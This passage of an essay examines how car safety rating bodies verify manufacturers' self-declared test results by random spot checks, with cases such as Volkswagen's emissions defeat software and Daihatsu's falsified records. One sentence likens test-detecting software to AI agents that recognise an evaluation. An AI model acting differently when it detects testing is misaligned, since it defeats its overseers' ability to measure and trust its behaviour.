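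A small game between a manufacturer and the rating body illustrates the consequences. The manufacturer has one doubtful cell and can either predict it honestly or overclaim. The rating body can either test the cell or leave it untested. The rating body loses 1 unit if it tests, and 5 units in credibility if it publishes a false claim. The manufacturer gains 1 from a false claim that goes untested and loses 3 from one that is tested. Each box lists the manufacturer's result first.

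| | Rating body tests | Rating body doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Manufacturer overclaims | −3, −1 | +1, −5 |

The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for the rating body to choose at random whether to test and for the manufacturer to choose at random whether to overclaim. If the rating body always tested, the manufacturer would be honest and the tests would be wasted. If the rating body then stopped testing, the manufacturer would overclaim, and testing would become worthwhile again.

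The rating body has to test just often enough that overclaiming brings no profit. If it tests with probability *p*, overclaiming earns the manufacturer (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 3 on average, which is zero when *p* is 25 per cent. The manufacturer overclaims just often enough that testing and not testing cost the rating body the same on average. A test costs 1 and an undetected overclaim costs 5, so the probability of overclaiming, *q*, satisfies 5*q* = 1 and is 20 per cent.

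In this game, a heavier penalty lets the rating body test less but doesn't make the manufacturer more honest. If the manufacturer lost 9 instead of 3, the rating body could reduce its testing to 10 per cent, but the manufacturer would still overclaim 20 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on the cost of a test and the harm of a missed false claim.

The rating body does much better if it can commit to a testing rate beforehand. Suppose it announces that it will test slightly more than 25 per cent of the time, and the manufacturer believes it. Overclaiming then loses money on average, so the manufacturer is honest. The rating body's average cost falls from 1 unit to just over 0.25. It must keep testing even though it expects to find nothing, because the manufacturer would overclaim if the tests stopped.

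A published protocol provides this kind of commitment. Euro NCAP requires at least ten verification tests for a car with accepted headform predictions, even if the manufacturer has a good record.

### Why the draw must be secret and come last

In the game, the rating body announces how often it tests but not which cells. In Euro NCAP's worked example, a manufacturer that knew in advance which ten cells would be tested could predict those correctly and claim green for the other 227. The verification tests would match its predictions perfectly, so the correction factor would be 1 and the car would score 9.6 out of 10 instead of 7.3.

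A manufacturer can also benefit from partial knowledge of which points will be tested. The correction factor makes a false claim break even only if the claimed point is as likely to be tested as the others. If the manufacturer knew that some points were half as likely to be tested as usual, perhaps because the person choosing them tended to avoid awkward places, the expected fine there would be only half the expected gain. Euro NCAP doesn't restrict where the selected points may lie, and the laboratory may even strike neighbouring points, provided that lasting damage from one test wouldn't affect the next. A rule that kept the tests apart might make some points less likely to be selected, even if it looked fairer.

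A manufacturer that could change its predictions after the draw would gain as much as if it had known the test points in advance, so before drawing, the rating body has to record the predictions in a form that nobody can alter. It also has to keep the first draw. If the secretariat could quietly draw again because the first sample looked unlucky or a manufacturer complained, it would change the chances of detection that deterrence depends on.

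### Is correction without punishment too weak?

Correcting the score removes the average profit from a false claim but adds no penalty. A critic could compare it to a tax office that asked evaders only for the unpaid tax, adjusted for the chance of being caught. Taxpayers would have little reason to be honest, because cheating would leave them no worse off on average.

One reply is that overclaiming makes the result less certain. In the two-colour example with proportional scoring and three tests, an honest manufacturer always gets 66.7 per cent. A manufacturer with five false claims gets 83.3 per cent half the time, 55.6 per cent about two times in five, and 27.8 per cent or nothing the rest of the time. A firm that has planned its advertising around a good rating would rather avoid that risk. But the argument fails for a firm just below a threshold, which may welcome the risk.

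Another reply is that manufacturers care about their reputation. That argument would be stronger if Euro NCAP had to publish how many tests each car failed. But the secretariat sees the results, and the same manufacturers come back with new models. If it combined the headform results of ten cars from one manufacturer, the standard error of the average factor would fall to about 0.02. It could then distinguish a persistent inflation of 5 per cent from chance, which it could not do from any single car.

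The best argument against heavy punishment is that honest manufacturers also make wrong predictions. Suppose a manufacturer reports what its simulations show, and each prediction has a 10 per cent chance of failing the test. By the detection formula, the chance of at least one failure in ten tests is 65 per cent, the same as for a manufacturer that deliberately inflated 10 per cent of its cells. A rule that punished any mismatch severely would therefore punish both equally often.

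The current self-claim rule already does some of this by allowing two extra runs after a failure. Without them, an honest manufacturer with a 10 per cent risk of failing each test would lose, on average, about 11 per cent of its score with three tests and 15 per cent with five. The extra runs reduce the loss to about 2 per cent in both cases, if the runs are independent. They don't reduce the loss from a false claim in a cell where the car always fails. The retests therefore separate honest errors from false claims better than a change in the penalty would, although the manufacturer has to pay for them.

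Manufacturers also respond to penalties by predicting more cautiously. Suppose there are 30 claimed cells, three self-claimed tests and an otherwise accurate predicted score of 90 per cent. Claiming green instead of yellow for one doubtful cell adds a quarter of a cell's credit but risks a third of the score if the laboratory tests that cell and it fails. Ignoring extra runs, the claim is worthwhile only if the manufacturer is at least 72 per cent sure of green. A harsher penalty would raise that threshold, and ratings would increasingly understate what cars can do.

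Becker measures a policy by the total loss to society, including the cost of the punishment itself, and he prefers fines partly because they cost society almost nothing. Taking away rating points, unlike a fine, changes the information that buyers receive. A car that avoids two thirds of the collisions in a scenario but scores zero after two failed tests looks worse than it is. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A secretariat might similarly look for reasons to set a test aside if one odd reading could ruin a car's rating.

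The critic is still right about the cases where correction doesn't fully remove the gain from overclaiming, such as the tolerance and the thresholds. A moderate penalty could cover these. For example, the rating body could deduct one and a half times any shortfall in the headform test instead of the shortfall alone. If the factor varies by 0.062 from draw to draw, a manufacturer with accurate predictions would lose about 1.2 per cent of its score on average through bad luck, which is small compared with the uncertainty that ten tests already leave in the score. A manufacturer whose true factor was 0.90 would end up about 5.6 per cent below its honest score.

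## Other programmes that rely on declared results

Euro NCAP has a laboratory strike at least ten points on every car whose headform predictions it accepts. The US government runs two programmes that accept manufacturers' results for whole models and test only some of those models. This saves far more testing than Euro NCAP's approach, but it gives manufacturers less reason to be honest, because the government will probably never test any given model. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund, accepts some crash tests that manufacturers run themselves, and it began accepting simulations in 2026. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested random re-measurement of pollution, along with other reforms, in a randomised trial.

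### Checkmarks for driver assistance

NHTSA has run the US New Car Assessment Program since 1978 and bases its crash star ratings on its own tests. For driver assistance, it relies on test data from manufacturers. If a manufacturer reports that a system such as forward collision warning meets the performance criteria, NHTSA gives the model a checkmark for that technology on its website. Each year NHTSA tests some of these systems itself. A system that fails no longer qualifies for its checkmark.

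NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) credits the checkmarks with encouraging manufacturers to improve their cars. When NHTSA added forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 per cent of vehicles had a system that met the criteria, compared with 92 per cent by 2023. For automatic braking, the share rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to over 80 per cent in model year 2023.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because sensors became cheaper over the same period and many manufacturers might have fitted the systems anyway. The figures also presumably depend largely on what manufacturers reported. They show that manufacturers took part, but not how often their reports were accurate.

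### Pedestrian protection

In November 2024, NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection to the programme and to accept manufacturers' data for it, the first time it had done so for crash protection. A car can earn up to 36 points, of which 18 are for head impacts, 9 for the upper leg and 9 for the lower leg. It gets a checkmark for earning at least 60 per cent of them.

NHTSA said it would rather use its own data but couldn't afford to test every model. It also thought requiring manufacturers to test every point physically would burden them too much, especially because equipment options can change the results. The motoring club AAA disagreed and wanted NHTSA to accept only physical tests.

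NHTSA asks for more data than Euro NCAP. A manufacturer must submit results for the legs as well as the head, and it can't mark any headform point as unpredictable. It may use simulations only if it has also physically tested a production-level car. NHTSA sets no minimum number of physical impacts, but the manufacturer must identify which points it tested, write a test report, and have the videos ready if NHTSA asks for them.

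The manufacturer also has to submit a HIC15 value for every headform point, although NHTSA originally proposed asking only for colours. Exact values don't stop a manufacturer from claiming the tolerance in advance, but they make this easier to spot. If a car had many values just below 650 and hardly any just above, NHTSA would have a reason to look more closely, and colours alone wouldn't show that pattern.

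### How NHTSA uses the correction factor

NHTSA will award checkmarks based on the data manufacturers submit, then check some of the cars that earned them. It won't check cars whose manufacturers report results below 60 per cent, because those cars get no credit.

For each car it picks, NHTSA selects ten headform points and has a contracted laboratory strike them. It adopted Euro NCAP's correction factor as well as the tolerance. Most commenters on the proposal supported the factor, and Honda noted that it had worked in other rating programmes. General Motors wanted NHTSA to verify only predicted results and accept physical test results without checks, but NHTSA made no exception for physical tests.

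The leg scores don't need a correction factor, because the laboratory tests enough points to replace all of the manufacturer's data. In NHTSA's worked example, the car has 13 upper-leg and 13 lower-leg points. Seven impacts are enough to score all 26, because NHTSA, like Euro NCAP, lets a result count for the other side of the car and for neighbouring points.

The same example has 136 headform points, for which the manufacturer predicts a total score of 81. The ten tested points are predicted to score 5.25 in total but score 4.50, so the correction factor is 0.857. NHTSA doesn't apply the factor to the 18 windscreen points that are green by default. It multiplies the remaining predicted score of 63 by the factor to get 53.99, then adds the 18 back for a total of 71.99. This lowers the head score from 10.72 to 9.53 out of 18.

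### What a failed check costs

The car in the example keeps its checkmark because, with its leg scores included, it has 22.45 points, or 62.3 per cent. A buyer would therefore not see that the car had lost more than a tenth of its head score, particularly as NHTSA treats the submitted values as confidential.

Even if the ten points had scored only 4.00, giving a factor of 0.76, the car would still have had 21.65 points, more than the 21.60 it needs. Euro NCAP's current rules would lead to an investigation in that case, because the factor is below 0.85.

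A larger weakness comes from checking only some of the cars. In Euro NCAP's headform test, the average loss from a false claim roughly equals the gain, because every car with accepted predictions goes through verification. In the US programme, a manufacturer can lose points only if NHTSA picks its car. NHTSA hasn't fixed the number of cars it will check, but if it checked one in ten, a manufacturer that claimed green for a red point would gain one grid point and lose only a tenth of a point on average. To restore the balance, NHTSA would have to deduct ten times as much from the cars it checks, which would be very harsh on manufacturers that made honest mistakes.

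The checkmark's 60 per cent threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to inflate their data for cars just below it. If a car's true score is 58 per cent, its manufacturer loses nothing if NHTSA catches the inflation, because the car wouldn't have had a checkmark anyway. NHTSA could therefore concentrate its limited tests on cars that claim only slightly over 60 per cent.

NHTSA also regulates vehicle safety, which gives it an advantage over a private rating body that depends on manufacturers' cooperation. Even so, its pedestrian decision sets no fine for inaccurate data. The penalty is a lower score, which matters only if the car drops below the threshold.

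### Where the US changes stand

In April 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a group of manufacturers and suppliers, asked NHTSA to delay the pedestrian assessment by at least a year. One of its complaints was that NHTSA still hadn't published the test procedures, so manufacturers couldn't evaluate their cars properly. In September 2025, NHTSA accepted several of the group's complaints, postponed the start from model year 2026 to 2027, and said it would publish the procedures later.

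A second NHTSA decision, from December 2024, covered driver assistance. It added blind spot warning and intervention, lane keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians, and made the existing automatic braking tests stricter. NHTSA also delayed these changes to model year 2027, but manufacturers that reported passing results for model year 2026 could still get checkmarks early. NHTSA had already published the test procedures, so manufacturers knew what they were declaring. It gave no early credit for pedestrian protection because manufacturers couldn't be sure that their tests would match the final method.

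On this timetable, the first pedestrian checkmarks are due for model year 2027 cars, which would usually go on sale in the second half of 2026. Evidence on how often the submitted data match NHTSA's tests will take longer, because NHTSA must first receive and approve the data, then test some of the cars.

The delay also gives NHTSA time to try out its procedures on model year 2025 vehicles and correct any ambiguities. Correcting them matters more when manufacturers do the testing. A single laboratory may interpret an unclear instruction the same way for every car, but twenty manufacturers may interpret it in several ways, and some will choose the one that suits their cars.

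### Which manufacturers IIHS trusts

IIHS accepts some results from manufacturers so that it can publish ratings soon after a new design goes on sale. How much it accepts depends on the manufacturer's record. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (October 2024) sets out the rules. In the small overlap test, only the front corner of the car hits the barrier.

| Vehicle | Side crash | Small overlap, driver's side | Small overlap, passenger's side | Automatic braking |
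|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign of a model IIHS has rated | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted if several of the manufacturer's models have rated well |
| New model from a manufacturer IIHS knows | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted if the car rated good in IIHS's own driver's-side test | Accepted if several of the manufacturer's models have rated well |
| Model from a manufacturer new to IIHS | Not accepted | Not accepted | Accepted if the car rated good in IIHS's own driver's-side test | Not accepted |

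IIHS didn't accept manufacturers' tests for headlights or for its updated moderate overlap crash, in which a larger part of the front hits the barrier. It replaced this policy in August 2025, according to its *Passenger vehicle test protocols and technical information*.

The rules for the small overlap test are a sensible way for IIHS to run one fewer crash test. IIHS first tests the driver's side of a new model itself, and only then lets the manufacturer test the passenger's side. A manufacturer could still reinforce one side and neglect the other, but it would have to falsify a crash test to hide this.

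IIHS also asks for much more evidence than Euro NCAP does for a self-claim. For a crash test, the manufacturer must send video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure pushed into the cabin, and the full recordings from the dummy's sensors. For automatic braking, it must send video and speed data. Faking all of this consistently would be much harder than entering a better colour in a grid.

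The evidence can still come from an unusually good car. IIHS buys the cars for its own crash tests from dealers, as its *About our tests* explains. When a manufacturer runs the test, the manufacturer chooses the car, which only has to be representative of production.

Automotive Fleet reports that IIHS also audits manufacturers' tests at random by repeating some of them at its own facility. The 2024 policy doesn't specify what share of tests IIHS repeats or any penalty if the results don't match. After settling the rating, IIHS destroys the detailed data and keeps only summary figures. This protects the manufacturer's secrets, but if a later audit raises doubts about a manufacturer, IIHS can't re-examine the detailed data from that manufacturer's earlier tests.

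### An audit of one test in two

IIHS's whiplash test, launched in January 2026, has a more formal check. A sled jolts a seat forward as if another vehicle had hit the car from behind, and sensors in a dummy measure the strain on the neck and spine. The test has two versions, with speed changes of 16 and 24 km/h. IIHS (2026) reported that only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned a good rating.

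The June 2026 draft of IIHS's *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Test Protocol* describes how IIHS checks manufacturers' results. IIHS obtains a seat and measures how it will position the dummy. It gives the manufacturer these measurements and the audit date. The manufacturer then submits results for both test speeds, from physical tests, simulations or both. IIHS randomly picks one of the speeds and runs the physical test. If its result agrees with the manufacturer's, IIHS accepts the manufacturer's results for both speeds. IIHS published a final version of the protocol in August 2026.

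As in Euro NCAP's procedure, the manufacturer has to submit its results before the draw. It can't submit new data after the audit. A false claim about one speed has a 50 per cent chance of being tested, compared with about 4 per cent for a single point on a headform grid.

IIHS also tries to avoid failing a manufacturer for differences unrelated to the seat. The sled doesn't reproduce exactly the same acceleration each time, so IIHS supplies recordings of the variation and recommends that manufacturers simulate several versions. It then uses a fixed method to select which simulation to compare with its own test. A manufacturer that submits both simulations and physical tests needs only one of the two pairs to pass.

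IIHS's draft *Whiplash Prevention Evaluation Rating Guidelines* (2026) sets the permitted error for six measurements. For example, the declared force pulling the head away from the torso must be within 200 newtons of the audit result. A seat gets no penalty points for a force of up to 500 newtons, one point above 500 and two above 700. IIHS chose the permitted errors so that an accepted result shouldn't be wrong by more than one threshold.

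IIHS averages the manufacturer's figure with its own for the speed it audits, so a manufacturer gains less by understating the force within the tolerance. Suppose a manufacturer expects 650 newtons but declares 500. If IIHS measures 650, the claim passes the audit, but the average is 575 and the seat still gets its penalty point. Under Euro NCAP's headform rule, the manufacturer would keep the full benefit of a claim within the tolerance.

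For the other speed, IIHS appears to rely only on the manufacturer's figures. A manufacturer could remove as many as seven penalty points at one speed by understating all six measurements within the permitted errors. A seat with seven points in total rates marginal, while a seat with none rates good. The manufacturer wouldn't need to know which speed IIHS would pick, because claims within the tolerance pass at either speed.

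IIHS plans to add simulations of more body sizes and kinds of impact without running many more physical tests, so the share of simulations it checks will fall. It also depends on manufacturers for the simulations because, as Automotive Fleet points out, it can buy a seat but not the manufacturer's computer model of it.

### Fuel-economy labels

Every new car in the US carries a label with its fuel economy in miles per gallon. The manufacturer runs the tests and reports the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats about 15 to 20 per cent of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The EPA picks some vehicles at random and others because it has doubts about them.

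In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The rollers have to resist the wheels as strongly as the air and the road would. To find the right setting, the manufacturer does a coastdown test on a track, in which the driver accelerates, shifts into neutral and lets the car slow down. A car that loses speed slowly meets little resistance, so the laboratory sets the rollers to resist less and the car uses less fuel in the test.

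The manufacturer declares two results, the vehicle's resistance and its fuel consumption. If the declared resistance is too low and the EPA uses it when repeating the roller test, the EPA will confirm a fuel consumption result that is too good. To find the error, it also has to repeat the coastdown test, which measures resistance.

### The Hyundai and Kia case

In 2012, the EPA received complaints from drivers that their Hyundais used more fuel than the labels indicated. EPA staff also found that their own results for the 2012 Hyundai Elantra differed from the company's data. They extended the investigation to other models from Hyundai and its sister company Kia and traced the discrepancy to the coastdown figures.

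On 2 November 2012, the EPA announced that the two companies would correct the labels for about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013. Most labels dropped by 1 or 2 mpg, but the highway figure for one version of the Kia Soul dropped by 6. The companies blamed procedural errors at their testing operation in South Korea. They offered to pay owners for the extra fuel, plus 15 per cent for the inconvenience.

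The US government, however, alleged that the companies had chosen favourable coastdown results instead of averaging a large number of tests. In November 2014, the companies agreed to a civil penalty of $100 million, at the time the largest under the Clean Air Act. They also gave up 4.75 million greenhouse gas credits, which the government valued at more than $200 million, and agreed to spend about $50 million on preventing further violations, including by auditing their own cars. A separate settlement with owners was worth up to $395 million.

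The government estimated that the roughly 1.2 million cars in its case would emit about 4.75 million tonnes more greenhouse gas than the companies had certified. Taking away the same number of credits therefore removed an advantage the companies should never have had, much as a correction factor does. The $100 million civil penalty, about $83 per car, came on top of that. NHTSA's pedestrian programme and Euro NCAP's headform test have no comparable penalty.

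The Elantra case is good evidence that government re-testing can uncover a large error, but weaker evidence for selecting cars at random. Complaints from drivers helped draw attention to the Elantra, and the EPA chose the other models because of what it had found. Inflated figures had already appeared on cars from three model years, even though the EPA repeated a far larger share of tests than Euro NCAP does on a headform grid. Repeating more tests would have helped little if those tests had used the same coastdown figures.

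### The Gujarat trial

Hyundai and Kia tested their own cars, but hiring an outside tester doesn't necessarily produce more honest results, as a trial in Gujarat showed. Large industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

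Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. In one group, the old system continued. In the other, they made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer controlled the payment.
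- Independent engineers returned to the plants and repeated a random sample of about 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants violated the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, and NHTSA could use exact values to detect the same pattern.

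Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Many auditors worked for plants in both groups, and the same auditor reported more honestly under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the conditions under which auditors worked, not from better auditors in one group.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters. This was probably because accurate reports allowed the regulator to identify and punish extreme violations.

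Because the researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, the trial is strong evidence that the package as a whole caused both improvements. It can't show how much the repeated readings contributed, because every plant in the reform group also had an auditor who was randomly assigned and centrally paid. The researchers introduced the accuracy bonus a year later, so they could compare auditors before and after it, but other things may also have changed between the two years.

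This limits what a rating body can learn from the trial. Euro NCAP checks predictions at random, but the manufacturer still produces them and benefits from a good result. The Gujarat auditors had no such interest once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. Random checks may work less well when whoever makes the claim still has a strong reason to exaggerate, but they may also matter more because nothing else restrains the claim. The trial had no group that could settle the question.

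### The programmes compared

The table includes Euro NCAP's headform test for comparison.

| Programme | Who measures first | What share is checked | Who selects the checks | What a mismatch costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP headform test | Manufacturer, by test or simulation | 10 to 20 points on every car with accepted predictions | Euro NCAP, at random | A correction to the whole predicted score, and an investigation if the error is large |
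| US pedestrian protection | Manufacturer, by test or simulation | Some of the cars with a checkmark; on each, 10 headform points and enough leg tests to cover the bumper | NHTSA | A lower score, and the checkmark if the total drops below 60 per cent |
| IIHS crash and braking tests run by manufacturers | Manufacturer, by physical test | Some tests, with no share set in the 2024 policy | IIHS, at random | No penalty set in the 2024 policy |
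| IIHS whiplash test | Manufacturer, by test or simulation | One of two speeds for each seat | IIHS, at random | IIHS doesn't use the failed results, and the manufacturer can't resubmit |
| US fuel-economy labels | Manufacturer, by physical test | About 15 to 20 per cent of tests | EPA, partly at random | Corrected labels and possible legal penalties, which cost Hyundai and Kia over $300 million in fines and lost credits |
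| Gujarat trial, reform group | Randomly assigned auditor with a fixed fee | About 20 per cent of readings | Researchers, at random | Lower pay for the auditor in the second year |

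## What a passed spot check can still miss

When a verification test matches the prediction, the rating body knows only that one car gave the declared result under the declared conditions. Three well-documented cases show what a match can miss. Daihatsu gave regulators false test records, Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test, and several manufacturers strengthened their cars mainly on the side that IIHS crash-tested. Repeating randomly selected tests on an ordinary production car would have exposed a small part of what Daihatsu did and nothing in the other two cases.

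### Daihatsu's false records

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, ran some of the tests for its own type approvals in Japan. In April 2023 it disclosed that it had improperly run side-impact tests on cars with altered door linings. ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments* traces the discovery to a whistleblower. A month later, Daihatsu admitted that it had also submitted false results for two hybrids, the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の衝突試験に係る型式指定申請における不正行為について* (2023), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, explains that the company was required to give examiners the results of its own pole-impact test on the driver's side but sent the passenger's-side results instead.

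An independent committee then found irregularities in 174 more items, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Staff had made false statements in test reports in 143 of these items, altered the car or the test in 28, and manipulated the original data in three.

After the ministry's inspectors visited Daihatsu, MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024) listed 156 irregular acts, including 14 that the company hadn't reported. The worst involved three small trucks whose airbags Daihatsu had rigged to fire by timer in crash tests. The ministry revoked their approval, as Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024) reports. Daihatsu had also presented altered cars to the government's own examiners, according to MLIT's order to the company, *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024). Watching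 a test is therefore little protection if the manufacturer has altered the car.

The ministry then checked whether the cars met the standards anyway. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024) gives the results for 45 models and four engines. All the engines and 42 of the models passed. The other three models, a single Daihatsu truck design sold under three brands, failed the standard for fuel leakage after a rear impact.

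Most of the Daihatsu models with false paperwork would therefore have passed random re-testing. If the ministry had picked ten of the 45 models and repeated every test on them, it would have had a 54 per cent chance of including at least one of the trucks that failed. With only a few tests per model, it would have been less likely to find a failure, because it might have left out the rear impact test. But these standards were pass-or-fail, while a rating body compares finer results. An invented HIC15 value can correctly show that a car meets the legal limit and still be one or two colour bands away from the measured result, so random checks should catch invented predictions more often than invented certificates.

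Independent re-testing was still worthwhile. In December 2023, Toyota said that the doors on one pair of models might not unlock properly after a side collision, and that the other cases met the standards. A Japanese branch of the testing company TÜV Rheinland had confirmed that the checks behind these findings were valid. Six months later, the ministry reported the fuel leakage, which the earlier checks had either missed or not covered.

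In Euro NCAP's scheme, invented records would do the most damage where the laboratory doesn't test, as with most sensor layers and corner cases. They could also affect other versions of the same car, because the laboratory tests one variant and Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) lets the manufacturer extend the rating to others, often with its own data. An electric version of a petrol car needs official crash tests. For a version with the steering wheel on the other side, or one that is 10 to 20 per cent heavier or lighter, in-house results are normally enough if they are within 10 per cent of the tested car's scores and the overall rating is no worse. A manufacturer could pass off one side's results as the other's here too, and Euro NCAP would find out only if it asked for more information.

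### Volkswagen's test recognition

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the US with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

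Volkswagen put this software in ordinary production cars, so picking one at random would have made no difference, and repeating the laboratory test would have produced another passing result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The measurements did not reveal the cause, and Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after more than a year of questions from regulators.

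Software could also recognise a crash-avoidance test. A robot turns the steering wheel, the car holds an almost exact speed on an empty track, and the obstacle is a soft replica of a car or person. No manufacturer seems to have been caught exploiting these clues. If one did exploit them, testing randomly chosen grid cells wouldn't reveal it, because the clues are much the same in every cell. AI agents that recognise an evaluation pose the same problem.

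### Cars strengthened on one side

When IIHS introduced its small overlap test of the front corner in 2012, it crashed cars only on the driver's side. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and many earned good ratings. In 2016, IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Nissan Rogue would have rated marginal and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

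The driver's-side ratings were accurate, and nobody had falsified anything. IIHS could have repeated the driver's-side test on any production car and got the same good result. It found the weakness in passenger-side protection only by running a test that the rating didn't include, and it began rating that protection in 2017.

A random draw stops manufacturers from neglecting one side if the grid covers both, as Euro NCAP's headform grid does. For models sold in left- and right-hand-drive versions, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) also makes Euro NCAP responsible for choosing at random which version to test, so a manufacturer can't count on the driver sitting on the left. Neither rule helps with a kind of crash that isn't in the assessment.

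### How Euro NCAP obtains its test cars

A manufacturer that could specially prepare the test car could pass a spot check without knowing which points the laboratory will test. Euro NCAP therefore requires a type-approved car from series production, selected at random, and decides for itself how to obtain it. It tests the best-selling variant with only the safety equipment that is standard across the range. According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, it can buy cars anonymously from dealers or take them from the factory. If the model isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP may instead pick vehicle identification numbers from a list the manufacturer supplies, according to its *The Car Selection Explained*.

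The VIN list is the easiest method to abuse, because a manufacturer could prepare every car on it. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2019) therefore rated the need for an audit as high if technicians found a part labelled "prototype" or "sample" on a car from a VIN list, but low if the car had been bought anonymously. In an audit, the laboratory repeated at least one of the main crash tests on a car known to come from mainstream production. The original result stood if every relevant score in the audit was at least 85 per cent of the original and the structure and safety equipment behaved the same way. Euro NCAP also reserved the right to audit any model at any time.

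The 2025 edition has no section on audits. If Euro NCAP suspects that a car has a prototype part, it now requires a retest and withholds the rating until it has the result. For the manufacturer's next two models, Euro NCAP won't use a VIN list and won't select a car until at least a month after the first deliveries. This delay penalizes a manufacturer that wants to advertise five stars at launch. If the manufacturer refuses to pay for tests of a standard car, Euro NCAP may pay for them itself, and it then publishes that it found prototype parts.

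All of this depends on someone noticing the part, but a hand-picked bonnet or an unusually well-calibrated camera may not be marked as special. Euro NCAP could guard against that by buying another car from a dealer a few months later and repeating some of the tests, which the 2019 audit rules clearly allowed.

A manufacturer can also have a bad result replaced if a test reveals an unexpected problem within four months of the first deliveries. It must find and correct the cause, pay for a retest, change production, and update the cars it has already built, through a recall or an equivalent measure. Euro NCAP then publishes only the new result, though it may tell consumers about the recall. As a result, the published ratings include fewer failures than occurred in testing.

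### Software that changes after the rating

Before each test, the laboratory compares the software version on the car's screen with the one the manufacturer declared as the latest. Euro NCAP publishes the version, so owners can check whether their car still runs the tested version, but they can't tell from the version number whether an update changed how the car brakes.

A rating stays valid for the rest of the three-year period in which Euro NCAP awarded it and for two more such periods, so it lasts between six and nine years. Every 12 months, the manufacturer must confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that the changed car would still meet the 10 per cent criterion for variants. If the manufacturer doesn't confirm this, Euro NCAP suspends the rating or may discontinue it. The manufacturer should describe the changes in a facelift about four months ahead and supply its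 own test data where appropriate.

Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers to check their own systems, and an update can reach a whole fleet months before the next review. Suppose drivers complain about unnecessary braking, and the manufacturer raises the confidence level required before the system brakes. The car might then brake too late in some test conditions where it used to stop in time. Euro NCAP would probably learn of this only if the manufacturer repeated the tests and reported the result. Rerunning ten of the original 129 frontal verification tests on a customer's car after a major update would be a safeguard that costs less than a new assessment.

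### Replies to the three cases

Robustness layers make it harder to tune a car to one exact test, and the layer with a human driver removes some of the clues that software could use to recognise a test. But the track and the targets stay the same, so the layers are better at exposing a fragile system than one that recognises tests.

No manufacturer can control the conditions on public roads. ETSC describes a road check of speed-limit information that is close to the test that exposed Volkswagen. That check works because a misread sign endangers nobody, but a tester can't send a pedestrian in front of a car in traffic to see whether it brakes. Manufacturers' field data show how well the sensors work on real roads, which simulations that assume perfect perception can't show, but a manufacturer could give Euro NCAP false records like those Daihatsu produced. Data that someone other than the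 manufacturer collected from randomly chosen customers' cars would be better evidence.

Governments can test cars already on sale, a practice called market surveillance. EU Regulation 2018/858, in force since September 2020, requires each member state to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations a year. It also allows the European Commission to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, a far heavier penalty than lost rating points. But these checks compare cars with the legal minimum, so a five-star car could lose much of its braking performance and still pass.

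Asking companies to investigate themselves is weaker than inspecting them. After the Daihatsu case, the Japanese government told 85 other companies to look for misconduct in their approval applications. Mazda, Yamaha, Honda, Suzuki and Toyota reported some, according to MLIT's *型式指定申請における不正行為の有無等に関する調査報告結果について* (2024). The other 80 reported none. Daihatsu's own report had left out 14 acts of misconduct that inspectors found in under three weeks, so some of those 80 may have missed something too.

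### Thirteen braking systems beyond the grid

Even a car with honest predictions and no hidden software may do well only in conditions close to those of the test. The reinsurance company Swiss Re ran a campaign in 2023 that bears on this. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, describe eight months of tests on twelve production cars and one prototype at a Euro NCAP-accredited track in Germany. They chose scenarios from accident data, weighting how often each kind of collision happens and how severe it is. Their speeds were mostly higher than Euro NCAP's at the time:

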